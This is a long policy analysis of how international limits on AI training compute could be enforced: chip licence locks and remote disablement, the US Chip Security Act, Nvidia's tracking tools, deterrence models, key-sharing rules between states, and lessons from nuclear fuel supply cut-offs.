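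Honest owners could also lose their connection to the authoriser through an accident or a cyberattack. Petrie would make licences last for days, so that owners have time to restore the connection or fetch new licences another way. Longer licences give honest owners more protection, but they also let a violator keep computing for longer after the enforcer has decided to act. Long licences don't help if the power fails too, because the chips then restart with an allowance of zero.

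It is unknown how well these defences would work on a large number of chips. Petrie's space estimates come from adding up published circuit sizes, not from measuring a finished chip. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* notes that proposals for enforcement in particular are still mostly policy ideas rather than designs an engineer could build. In a convincing test, skilled attackers would have plenty of time to try to unlock a batch of locked chips, and testers would also measure how often the system stops honest users by mistake.

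### The chips already sold

Chips already in data centres do not contain this hardware. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) explains that nobody can add licensing to them unless they already have suitable firmware, so the gap will last as long as today's chips remain useful. A firmware lock could cover some of them, but their owners would have to install it, and a state considering breaking its cap would probably keep the old firmware.

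Even if every new chip had a working lock from now on, the old ones would matter for years. Suppose, as in the earlier calculations, that the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year and 10% of the old chips go out of use each year. After three years, chips without locks would provide only about 5% of the world's compute. But 14.7 million of today's 20.2 million chips would still be running, and 1% of those, hidden in one place, could reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in under five hours. Locks on new chips would therefore soon limit a state that wanted to lead the world in AI, but would do much less to enforce a strict cap.

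The delay before the first locked chips arrive makes this worse. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls hardware development time a central unresolved constraint, because new AI chips take years to design and manufacture, and even longer to displace older ones. If locked chips took two years to reach the market and growth continued at the same rate, the world would by then have the equivalent of about 126 million H100s without locks.

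Buyers also have to accept the locks. Most would prefer a chip that nobody else can stop, and a state that expected a dispute would pay much more for one. Enforcers could insist on locks only if every available seller included them, which requires the same control over the few firms in the supply chain as an embargo. A state that can make its own chips, or buy them from someone outside the agreement, doesn't have to accept locks.

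Remote disablement starts with making locks a condition of sale. It can work faster than refusing to sell, but only after enforcers have controlled supply for years, well enough to get locked chips into the violator's data centres. Barnett suggests reducing the number of chips that need locks by selling fewer directly to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead. Cloud providers could then cut off these buyers without special hardware.

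The RAND scheme resembles Intel On Demand, which uses licences to control access to features of Intel's processors. That suggests customers will tolerate licences in hardware for ordinary business reasons, though they may not if a foreign government can withhold the licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because many states would refuse to give anyone that much power over them. Researchers have suggested requiring several countries to agree before disabling anything, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

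### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers are close to requiring something much milder. Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill would require exporters to be able to check where their AI chips are, mainly to stop smuggling to China. Bill Foster, a cosponsor and Illinois Democrat who used to design chips, had originally wanted more. Shortly before the bill appeared, Reuters reported that he also planned to stop chips from starting up if they lacked a proper licence under export controls.

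The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main requirement. Within a year of the law taking effect, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted an exported chip. The mechanism must be feasible on the day the law is enacted, so the department probably could not demand new hardware of the kind Petrie describes.

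The department could choose among several methods. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, lists inspections, statements by companies, and location signals. Location signals are the strictest option, since a chip would have to send one whenever it came online. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, considers the range of methods an advantage because on-site audits also suit data centres that stay offline. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the bill requires only "periodic" audits, not random or short-notice ones as in nuclear inspections. The criticism is fair, because an audit that the owner expects is much less likely to find anything.

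None of these methods can shut down a chip. If a chip fails a location check, officials learn that it may be missing, but it keeps running. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the US think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a draft law that prohibited any feature that could disable a chip without due process. The draft left the question of slowing chips to a later feasibility study. If the final law keeps those terms, the Commerce Department could hardly use it to require a dead man's switch.

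Location checks would still help an enforcer. To refuse licences to particular chips, the enforcer has to know who owns them, and the checks would supply much of that information. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* adds that if many chips stopped reporting at the same time, the authorities would be alerted to a possible violation.

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the bill and two others to the annual defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Support grew in November after a spy scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. House Speaker Mike Johnson then spoke of a growing consensus on limiting chip exports to China (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott first signalled support for the measures on December 3 (Political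 Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker who needed to approve the package. As of December 4, Congress had not published the final text. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law if it stays in the package. But a similar chip measure, the Gain AI Act, dropped out of last year's defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

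One of the other two bills, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. The other, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. The ban would strengthen the embargo but make remote disablement less useful later, because if China can't buy new American chips, its data centres will have no chips with American locks, however good the locks become.

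### What Nvidia says about tracking and kill switches

Nvidia has publicly refused to build kill switches. In August 2025, days after Chinese regulators questioned it about suspected backdoors, it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Nvidia wrote that its GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip it sells for AI) "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It argues that hackers and hostile states would find and exploit any such control, and that customers would stop trusting American technology. It compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

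Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It gave the government a way to read messages encrypted with the chip. Researchers soon found serious flaws, and users lost confidence in it. An important difference with an operating licence is that the authoriser doesn't need to see any of the owner's data. But a foreign ministry might well distrust and avoid a chip that the US government can stop, even if the government can't read anything on it.

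The warning about hackers applies more strongly to a secret command controlled by one organisation than to a published design with thousands of independent blocks, although hackers would still want to steal the signing keys. Nvidia also mentions CT scanners, air-traffic radar and game consoles that contain its chips. A rule limited to the largest data-centre chips would not affect most of those devices, but it would affect hospital software that runs in data centres. Nvidia has a commercial reason to take this position because it sells worldwide, but its security concerns are reasonable.

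Nvidia's position on tracking is less clear. It belongs to the Semiconductor Industry Association, which came out against the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America. But in November, Foster told MIT Technology Review that the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in private technical discussions had been "yeah, of course we can do this".

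Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions, but the account is plausible. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", and reports that working prototypes already exist on H100s. Nvidia also announced a product in December 2025, Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and can indicate which country the chips are in.

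On November 30, 2026, Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). These companies will have to prove where their chips are, and a new compliance chief will report to the board and to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). On December 3, Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing that computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China.

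The Fleet Intelligence software determines a chip's location from server-reported data and signal delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, or roughly half a percent of the world's AI chips. Nvidia's new requirement for emerging overseas cloud providers will raise that number, but smugglers are unlikely to choose to install the software, and removing the software doesn't stop the chip from working.

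In the new year, Congressman Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. This would revive the part of the 2025 plan that the Chip Security Act left out. Foster says Nvidia's private remarks were about tracking, and they give no reason to think the company would accept licences. A firmware lock might be ready fairly soon if Congress required one, but a lock built into the chip's circuits would have to wait for a new generation of hardware.

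## Which threat is believed, and which promise

Even an unbreakable lock will not deter a state that expects nobody to use it. Deterrence must work before a violation, so it depends on how likely detection and punishment seem and on how severe the punishment would be.

### When a threat deters

A threat deters a violation if

p × c × D > G

Here p is the chance that others detect the violation, and c is the chance that they then carry out the threat. D is the violator's loss, with later years counting for less, and G is its gain from cheating. All four are the violator's own estimates, so an enforcer that is determined but looks hesitant has a low c.

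The numbers in this example are invented. A state values its supply of new chips at 10 a year for ever, but a cut-off would cause it no loss for the first two years because it could use its existing stock. If enforcers disabled its chips instead, it would lose 15 a year for three years, starting at once. The chance of detection is 0.8 either way. The state puts c at 0.7 for refusing supply and 0.3 for disabling chips.

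If next year counts for 0.8 as much as this year, the discounted losses are:

- Supply: 10 × (0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ + …) = 32
- Disablement: 15 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8²) = 36.6

Multiplying by p and c gives the expected losses.

| Weight of next year | Loss of supply | Expected loss of supply | Loss from disablement | Expected loss from disablement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 32 | 17.9 | 36.6 | 8.8 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.8 | 26.3 | 6.3 |

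For the patient state in the top row, the two penalties are about equally painful, and refusing supply deters better only because the state is more likely to believe that threat. Disablement would deter equally well if c rose from 0.3 to about 0.61. It would deter better than refusing supply if the state valued next year less than about 0.67 times as much as this year.

A state might care little about later years because it expects to win quickly. If it believes that a forbidden model will give it a decisive lead within a year, a chip shortage in the third year hardly matters to it. Unfortunately, this is also the state that the others most want to stop.

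Disablement can also interrupt the violation, an advantage the condition leaves out. Suppose the patient state would gain 10 from a forbidden training run. The expected loss of 8.8 is too small to deter it. But if there is a 24% chance (0.8 × 0.3) that the enforcers stop the run before it produces anything useful, the expected gain falls to 7.6, which is less than the expected loss, so the state would do better to comply. Refusing to supply more chips can't stop a run that the state can finish with the chips it already has.

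*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to companies that handle personal data in India. It assumes that complying costs a company 100 million rupees a year, while a breach that the regulator detects and punishes would cost it 3.5 billion in fines and lost reputation. On these figures, the company should comply if the chance of such a breach is above about 3%. With penalties that large, a regulator gains more from hiring investigators than from raising the fine.

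Detection between states need not be near certain either. In an example from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a 32% chance of catching a secret violator in time makes cheating no better than complying. By the same arithmetic, if the other side acted on only 70% of the violations it caught, it would have to catch about 46% of all violations in time. If it acted on only 30%, even certain detection would not be enough to deter cheating.

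With a 32% chance of detection, a state that cheats anyway still has a 68% chance of success. To reduce that to 10%, the monitors would have to find violations about six times as fast, in about five months on average instead of 31. *Agreements Have a Clock* also points out that a country has to pay for the monitoring, and may refuse to join if the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Cheap monitoring may therefore deter a government that weighs the odds, but not one that is desperate or badly misjudges them.

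### What makes an enforcer act

Refusing supply costs the supplier sales. The state in the earlier example buys 4,000 chips a month, which at $25,000 each comes to $1.2 billion a year. The supplier therefore has good reason to lobby for an exception, especially if a rival would take the order. Disabling chips that the state has already paid for loses the supplier no sales that day, but every other customer will notice.

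In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD sell China two weaker AI chips, the H20 and the MI308, in return for 15% of the revenue. It had raised the idea of limiting the H20 only that April. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) argues that a levy does not reduce a security risk, and that other companies might now expect to buy exemptions from controls. A state considering a violation could conclude that c falls when enough money is at stake. The administration has since tightened its controls, which makes c harder to estimate from its record.

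Allies have to agree too. Chatham House notes that American governments used a lot of political capital to persuade the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to restrict their own sales, at considerable cost to those countries. These allies will be harder to persuade next time if Washington sells exceptions to its own rules. An ally will also hesitate to go first if it doubts that the others will follow, since it could lose its customers without hurting the violator.

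Enforcers may also ignore a violation to save the agreement. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. An AI agreement would create the same temptation, particularly if a breach looked small and the talks had taken years.

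Fear of escalation probably lowers c more for disablement than for refusing supply. The economist Thomas Schelling explains why in "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. An invasion is a sudden act that demands a response, but cutting off supplies, he writes, "does little the first day and not much more the second". Nobody gets hurt at first, and the target can end the pressure at any time by giving in.

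Schelling's example is from June 1945, when French forces had occupied a province in northern Italy and said they would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew from the Aosta Valley, and the army withdrew. Withholding supplies suited that case unusually well because France was an ally and its army depended completely on American supplies. A rival with a large stock of chips and its own factories could hold out for much longer.

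Letting an operating licence expire resembles Truman's method, because the enforcer only stops providing something. But its effects are more like those of an attack, since data centres would shut down within days. A government that had just lost its data centres would probably care more about the damage than about whether the enforcer had acted or only withheld a renewal. It might retaliate, and that risk is a reason to doubt that the enforcer would carry out the threat.

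Once a forbidden run is under way, the enforcers want the state to stop something it is already doing. Schelling calls this "compellence", as opposed to deterrence, and considers it harder. Compellence needs a clear demand, a deadline and a penalty that works within the deadline. A supply cut-off that takes two years to hurt is poorly suited to ending a five-month run. Remote disablement, if the lock works, stops the run whether or not the state gives in.

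### Automatic penalties

One way to raise c is to take the decision away from the people who might back down. Schelling compares this to burning a bridge behind an army so that it can't retreat. If a government could still change its mind, the other side would expect it to offer what Schelling's children called "one more chance".

Hardware makes an automatic penalty possible. Petrie and colleagues distinguish common rules, which apply to every chip, from discretionary licences, which an authority can refuse to a particular owner. A built-in cap could block a chip from taking part in a larger run. Nobody would have to decide to impose the penalty, so c would be close to 1 for as long as the lock held. But the chip can only react to what it can detect, which would not include a forbidden run that the same state had hidden on chips without locks. To punish that run, an authority would have to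 decide to refuse a discretionary licence.

An automatic penalty for every suspected breach would also punish innocent states. If a system monitored 200 data centres and wrongly flagged each one once every 200 months on average, it would shut down a compliant data centre about once a month.

In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, the political scientist Dan Reiter (2025) reviews the main Cold War crises and concludes that states mostly avoided tying their hands because they feared being dragged into the wrong war. They kept their commitments flexible, even when this made them somewhat less credible. If he is right, governments are unlikely to accept a treaty that automatically shuts off a great power's chips. They might accept a smaller automatic step, such as a pause in deliveries, while keeping the decision to disable chips for themselves.

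Governments can also make a threat more believable without making it automatic. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes how leaders can tie their hands by making a public threat that would be embarrassing to abandon, or sink costs by spending money in advance, as when a government mobilises troops. A supplier state could tie its hands with a law that requires a cut-off after a confirmed breach. It could sink costs by paying to build and regularly test a licensing system. The law would probably raise c more, because money already spent doesn't reduce what the supplier would lose by punishing a violator later.

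### The promise to spare those who comply

A threat to shoot someone if they take another step works only if they also believe that stopping will keep them safe. Schelling argues that governments neglect this assurance because they concentrate on the threat. *The Diplomacy of Violence*, another of his chapters, adds that the pain must appear to depend on the target's behaviour. If a state expects punishment whether or not it cheats, the threat gives it no reason to comply.

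The deterrence condition can include this. Let q be the chance that a state which keeps its commitment suffers the penalty anyway. Cheating then raises the chance of punishment only from q to p × c, and the condition becomes

(p × c − q) × D > G

If q is 0.1 and the patient state's other numbers stay the same, the value of the threat to withhold supply falls 18%, from 17.9 to 14.7, and the value of the threat to disable chips falls 42%, from 8.8 to 5.1. Mistrust weakens the threat to disable chips more because its c was already low, and at a q of 0.24 that threat would deter nothing. The June 2026 order to Anthropic, which cut off allies that had broken no promise, may have raised both c and q.

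Fearon's earlier paper, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explains why such promises are hard to make. States have a commitment problem when they would all prefer a deal to a conflict but cannot bind themselves to keep it. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings don't help, because the one who is shot won't be alive to retaliate.

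Peace can hold only if the advantage of striking first is small enough. Suppose two equal states each have a 70% chance of winning if they strike first and 30% if they strike second, and that fighting costs each of them 10% of the value of what they are disputing. Each would need at least 60% of it to hold back, and they cannot both get that much. If striking first gave only a 55% chance of winning, each would accept 45%, and they could agree. Powell (2006) traces several of Fearon's commitment problems to the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power.

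A head start in AI could produce such a shift. Quickly detecting cheating and disabling the chips remotely would reduce the advantage of cheating first, while refusing to sell more chips would come too late to reduce it much. But if only one state could disable chips remotely, it would have a very large first-strike advantage.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman find a similar dilemma in arms control. They model a deal in which one state agrees not to arm and the other monitors it. The monitoring must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

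The condition for deterring secret arming is

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × B − k

In each period, λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that monitors detect it if it hasn't yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates, which the monitoring state can offer as a reward, and δ is the weight given to the next period. B is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than if caught and punished, and k is the cost of arming.

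With invented values of δ = 0.9, S = 10, B = 40 and k = 1, monitors need a 21% chance of detection if arming has a 10% chance of success in each period. If the chance of success is 20% instead, they need a 61% chance of detection. An AI agreement would therefore need much better monitoring if a secret project could succeed quickly.

Iraq shows how the other half of the dilemma can wreck a deal. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that by the late 1990s Iraq had nothing to hide but believed the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Its obstruction sustained suspicions that it was cheating. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count without entering naval bases.

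A registry of chip locations creates some danger because an attacker could use it to find targets. A remote lock is more dangerous because it gives the enforcer both information and the means to disable the chips. Conditional supply reveals mostly what a buyer has ordered, and if the supplier breaks its promise, the buyer still has the chips it already received and some time to react. States should therefore accept conditional supply with weaker guarantees than they would demand for remote disablement.

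### Promises that governments can take back

A supply assurance is usually only as reliable as the government that gives it. Chavez points out that only the US government can give one for American technology, by limiting its own power. Its power to cut off buyers is currently permanent because it rests on laws passed by Congress, but the next administration can withdraw most of its promises not to use that power. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office.

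Stating a promise publicly and often gives it some force. Chavez argues that Washington would suffer consequences for breaking its "ironclad" assurance to the United Arab Emirates without a compelling reason. Chavez also wants Washington to list in advance the acts that could get a trusted partner cut off, such as diverting technology, and eventually to write the limits into law. An AI agreement could likewise name a breach of the training cap as one of the few permitted grounds for a cut-off, which would make both the threat and the promise clearer.

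A promise is strongest when the party making it gives up the ability to break it. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building its future satellites without the ability to do so. An enforcer of AI commitments can't go that far, because it needs to keep the power to punish violators, but it can share that power so that no single government can use it alone.

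### Who holds the keys

The chip itself can enforce this kind of sharing, because it runs only if it receives the right signatures. The third report on FlexHEG, the tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, discusses several ways of dividing the power to sign (Aarne and Petrie, 2025, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). One suggestion is for the chip to accept a licence from any one of several major states, so that it would stop only if all of them refused.

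An invented example shows how much the rule matters. Five states hold keys, and each has a 5% chance of refusing a licence to a state that has kept its commitment and a 90% chance of refusing one to a violator. They decide independently, except in the last column, where one of them always protects the violator.

| Rule for issuing a licence | Innocent state disabled | Violator disabled | Violator disabled despite a protector |
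|---|---|---|---|
| One holder decides | 5% | 90% | 0% if the holder is the protector |
| All five must sign | 23% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Any one may sign | About 1 in 3 million | 59% | 0% |
| Any three must sign | 0.1% | 99% | 95% |

If one state's signature is enough to license a chip, wrongly shutting down another state's chips is almost impossible, but a single ally can keep a violator's chips running indefinitely. A violator with a key could also license its own chips, unless they accepted only other states' signatures. If every key-holder must sign, no ally can protect a violator, but any key-holder can shut down all the others' chips by refusing to sign. If only one state holds a key, only that state has this power.

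Requiring three signatures out of five looks best in the table, but real governments don't decide independently. Three allies could agree to disable the chips of a state that had done nothing wrong. If a violator held one key and a loyal ally held another, all three of the other keyholders would have to sign, and the chance of disabling the violator's chips would fall to 73%. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on their own veto because they fear such alliances.

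The rules also differ in how many keys a thief would need. With the joint signatures that Petrie recommends, a single stolen key is useless, but if any one state's signature were enough, a thief would need to steal only the least protected of the five keys. This makes it hard for one rule to prevent both theft and abuse.

For chips that enforce common rules, Aarne and Petrie propose that all the approving states must sign a new set of rules, but a majority can extend the life of the current set. Without majority extensions, a state that had secretly unlocked its own chips could shut down everybody else's by refusing to sign the next update. If one state alone could grant an extension, it could publicly approve stricter rules and secretly keep using the old ones in some of its own data centres.

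The chips could also always let small clusters run, even after their permission expires, as Aarne and Petrie suggest. This would limit the harm from a wrongful refusal, though they think early versions of the hardware could hardly support it.

### When two rivals would keep the deal

Against a great power, the most believable threat may be to stop complying as well. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to test whether that would hold an agreement together. Two rival states or blocs each choose whether to keep the agreement or cheat in secret. Once one detects the other's cheating, both race without restrictions. The payoffs are:

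- 1 for each side if both keep the agreement.
- U(W) for a side that wins the race without a catastrophe.
- 0 for a side that loses the race, and 0 for both if there is a catastrophe, such as a great war or losing control of AI.

P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe. P(W|D) is the chance that the side that cheats first wins, if no catastrophe happens. Keeping the agreement is better than cheating if

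U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

In their main case, Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and that racing carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. Cheating is then worthwhile only for a side that expects at least a 74% chance of winning. They chose 10% partly because the median machine learning researcher in a 2023 survey put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more, and they expect an uncontrolled race to be more dangerous than that.

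| Value of winning, U(W) | P(doom) | Chance of winning above which cheating pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |

The result depends heavily on how much the states want to win. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a side that could raise its chance of winning the race from 50% to 56% would already be tempted to break the agreement.

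If P(doom) is above a certain threshold, cheating is never worthwhile, even for a side that is certain to win. Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1/U(W), but their inequality implies 1 − 1/U(W). When U(W) is 1.5, the threshold is 33% rather than 67%, so a smaller risk is enough to sustain the agreement.

The model probably makes cheating look worse than it would to a real government, because it scores losing to a rival as badly as a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74% threshold in the main case would fall to 68%. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge the problem but expect their general conclusion to hold despite it.

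The same calculation applies to the decision to join the agreement. In the main case, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would value the race at 1.08, slightly more than it would value the agreement. It would join if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17%, or if the other side offered concessions worth another 8%. That seems achievable, at least if both governments take the risk of catastrophe seriously.

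### Verification alone or built-in restrictions

Aarne and Petrie argue that an agreement may break down sooner if the chips themselves prevent cheating than if it rests on verification alone, with chips that only report what they are doing. Under verification alone, a state that catches its rival cheating can immediately use its own chips without restrictions, so the cheater gains little and P(W|D) stays close to 50%.

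If restrictions are built in, the cheater may have spent years secretly looking for a way around them, and when it succeeds, the other side's chips are still locked. The other side might even need the cheater's signature to change the rules. If this raised P(W|D) from, say, 60% to 80%, the expected value of cheating in the main case would rise from 0.81 to 1.08, and the agreement would no longer be stable.

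With remote disablement, a lock that one side can secretly break is worse for the honest side than no lock, unless the honest side can quickly unlock its own chips. States would need to agree on a way to unlock those chips after a confirmed violation, and the violator must not be able to block it.

The argument for verification alone fails if a short violation can be decisive. A state might use all its chips for a forbidden project and gain an unbeatable advantage, or cause a catastrophe, before anyone could respond. Built-in restrictions would then be safer because the state would have to break them first. In 2025, Aarne and Petrie thought this scenario not very plausible, because near-real-time verification might leave the state only hours to act.

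Verification this fast is a lot to assume. In the example from *Agreements Have a Clock*, monitors just good enough to deter cheating take 31 months on average to find it. Verifying known data centres might be almost immediate, but finding a hidden one could take far longer. The longer detection takes, the weaker the case for relying on verification alone.

The collapse of an agreement without built-in restrictions could also be more dangerous, because both sides could switch large numbers of unrestricted chips to forbidden work the same day. Fear of such a collapse might help keep them in the agreement.

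### A mutual veto over compute

Two rivals could each hold the power to disable the other's chips. Aarne and Petrie describe a mutual veto in which each bloc could withhold operating licences from much of the other's AI compute. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart mention that the other party to an agreement, instead of a regulator, could sign a chip's licence.

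Aarne and Petrie don't expect the veto to be used often. It would give a state that is falling behind a way to press the leader to slow down or share its technology. They compare it to a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues in which rivals threaten sabotage to deter each other from seizing a decisive lead in AI, and call the veto a less explosive version, "both literally and figuratively".

A mutual veto strengthens the promise not to abuse a lock, because a state that wrongly disabled its rival's chips would soon lose its own. But it also weakens the threat to punish a real violation, since the enforcer would immediately lose computing power too. That loss could make c even lower than in the earlier example.

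The United States would also lose far more than China if both sides used their vetoes, because it has received about seven times as much of the world's new AI compute as China since 2022. That might make the arrangement attractive to China, and the United States would probably want a large concession in return.

When the licences expire matters too. If both sides used week-long licences that expired on different days, one side could collect its new licences, refuse the other's, and run its chips for up to a week while its rival's stood idle. This is a small version of the gunslingers' problem. The two sides could avoid most of it by making all licences expire at the same moment.

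A narrower veto would cover only new kinds of training runs that advance the frontier, or much larger deployments of existing models, so hospitals and banks could keep working during a dispute. Aarne and Petrie consider this narrower veto harder to implement, because the hardware would have to recognise such a run.

Neither rival would want to hand over control of its chips first. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the two sides take turns, each placing some of its chips under a binding commitment. If they committed 5% of their chips at a time and one side stopped partway, the other would have committed at most 5% more of its chips than the side that stopped.

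## What nuclear fuel supply shows

Since the 1950s, governments have sold nuclear reactors and fuel to countries that promised not to use them for weapons. Some buyers broke the promise or prepared to. Suppliers then threatened to stop supplying them with fuel, and in a few cases did so.

### Why reactors depend on their suppliers

Most power reactors are light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water and need fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235, the kind of uranium that splits easily. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7%. Raising that share is called enrichment, and few countries can do it. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make the roughly 90% uranium-235 used in bombs, so suppliers prefer to sell fuel rather than enrichment technology.

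The operator of a light-water reactor has to replace part of the fuel every year or two. If a supplier stopped deliveries just after a refuelling, a reactor on an 18-month cycle would run normally for a year and a half before shutting down, or for three years if the operator had one spare load.

Heavy-water reactors, such as Canada's CANDU, can run on natural uranium, so their owners don't need anyone to enrich it. Any uranium reactor also produces plutonium, the other material for bombs, which a reprocessing plant can extract from the spent fuel. Heavy-water reactors produce more of it, so they suit a weapons programme better.

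In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Nicholas Miller (2017) counts only twelve countries that make fuel rods for light-water reactors, against 31 with working nuclear power programmes. As early as 1957, a US National Security Council report argued that the American lead in nuclear technology would help to win acceptance for safeguards. The Soviet Union used fuel supplies to control its clients' nuclear programmes.

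The United States also kept the price of its enriched uranium low to steer buyers toward reactors that used it. Sweden had planned to produce plutonium for weapons as a by-product of making electricity. By 1963, Swedish officials had concluded that light-water reactors using American enriched uranium made more financial sense, partly because of the low price. The fuel came with US inspections, which made it harder to build a bomb. Miller considers dependence on American fuel a significant reason, though not the only one, why Sweden gave up its plan for nuclear weapons.

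### Contracts, a law and a suppliers' club

At first, the United States set its conditions in a separate cooperation agreement with each buyer. These agreements mostly covered the equipment and fuel the United States had supplied, so a buyer could admit inspectors to its American reactor and still use a reactor from another country however it liked.

India demonstrated the weakness in May 1974, when it set off a nuclear device. Eliza Gheorghe (2019) reports in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that the plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied reactor and that American reprocessing technology was essential to producing it. India was able to call the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" because its suppliers had asked for peaceful use without clearly ruling out explosions.

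The main suppliers formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in response, an informal club whose members agree on guidelines and apply them through their own export laws. France and West Germany joined only after pressure from Washington and Moscow. The guidelines of January 1976 asked members not to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants to countries that had none, and put any such sale under intrusive inspection.

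The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 went further by letting a country buy American nuclear goods only if it accepted safeguards on all its nuclear facilities, including those that other countries had supplied. Miller notes that the NSG adopted the same condition in 1992. For those 14 years, a buyer that refused the American terms could still look for another NSG member with less strict ones.

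### India finds another seller

General Electric built two light-water reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay, which began commercial operation in 1969. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States was to supply all their enriched uranium until 1993. Prime Minister Morarji Desai told India's parliament in March 1978 that the country's other nuclear power stations had different designs and did not need enriched uranium. The plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test had not come from Tarapur either. By withholding fuel, the United States could therefore threaten only the electricity from one plant.

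The cut-off took years. A consignment of 7.6 tonnes was due in September 1977 but was held up because the US Congress was still considering the new law, according to the Parliament of India's record of the statement. In January 1978 President Carter told the Indian parliament that the fuel would come, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then delayed its release. In 1980 Carter overruled the commission to release more fuel.

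India would not open all its facilities to inspectors. In 1982 France agreed to take over the fuel supply to Tarapur, according to the Wisconsin Project's *India Nuclear Milestones*, and the first French fuel arrived in May 1983. Ten years later France announced that it would stop. Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993) reported that some Indian officials saw this as a ploy to make India sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). China and later Russia then supplied fuel, and Tarapur never had to close for lack of a seller.

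Withholding spare parts may have hurt more than withholding fuel. Business India (1993) reported that an American embargo on spares forced operators to lower each reactor's rating from 210 to 160 megawatts, a loss of nearly a quarter, though ageing equipment probably explains some of that. Another supplier could copy the fuel more easily than General Electric's parts. This is a reason to expect that refusing to service chipmaking machines would be harder to evade than refusing to sell a standard product.

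The cut-off also broke an American promise. The United States applied the 1978 Act to a contract it had signed 15 years earlier, and Business India complained that Washington stopped supply ten years before its obligation ended. The Americans could answer that India had changed the situation by testing. But a future buyer would notice that Congress could add a condition to a supply assurance long after the buyer had paid for the reactors.

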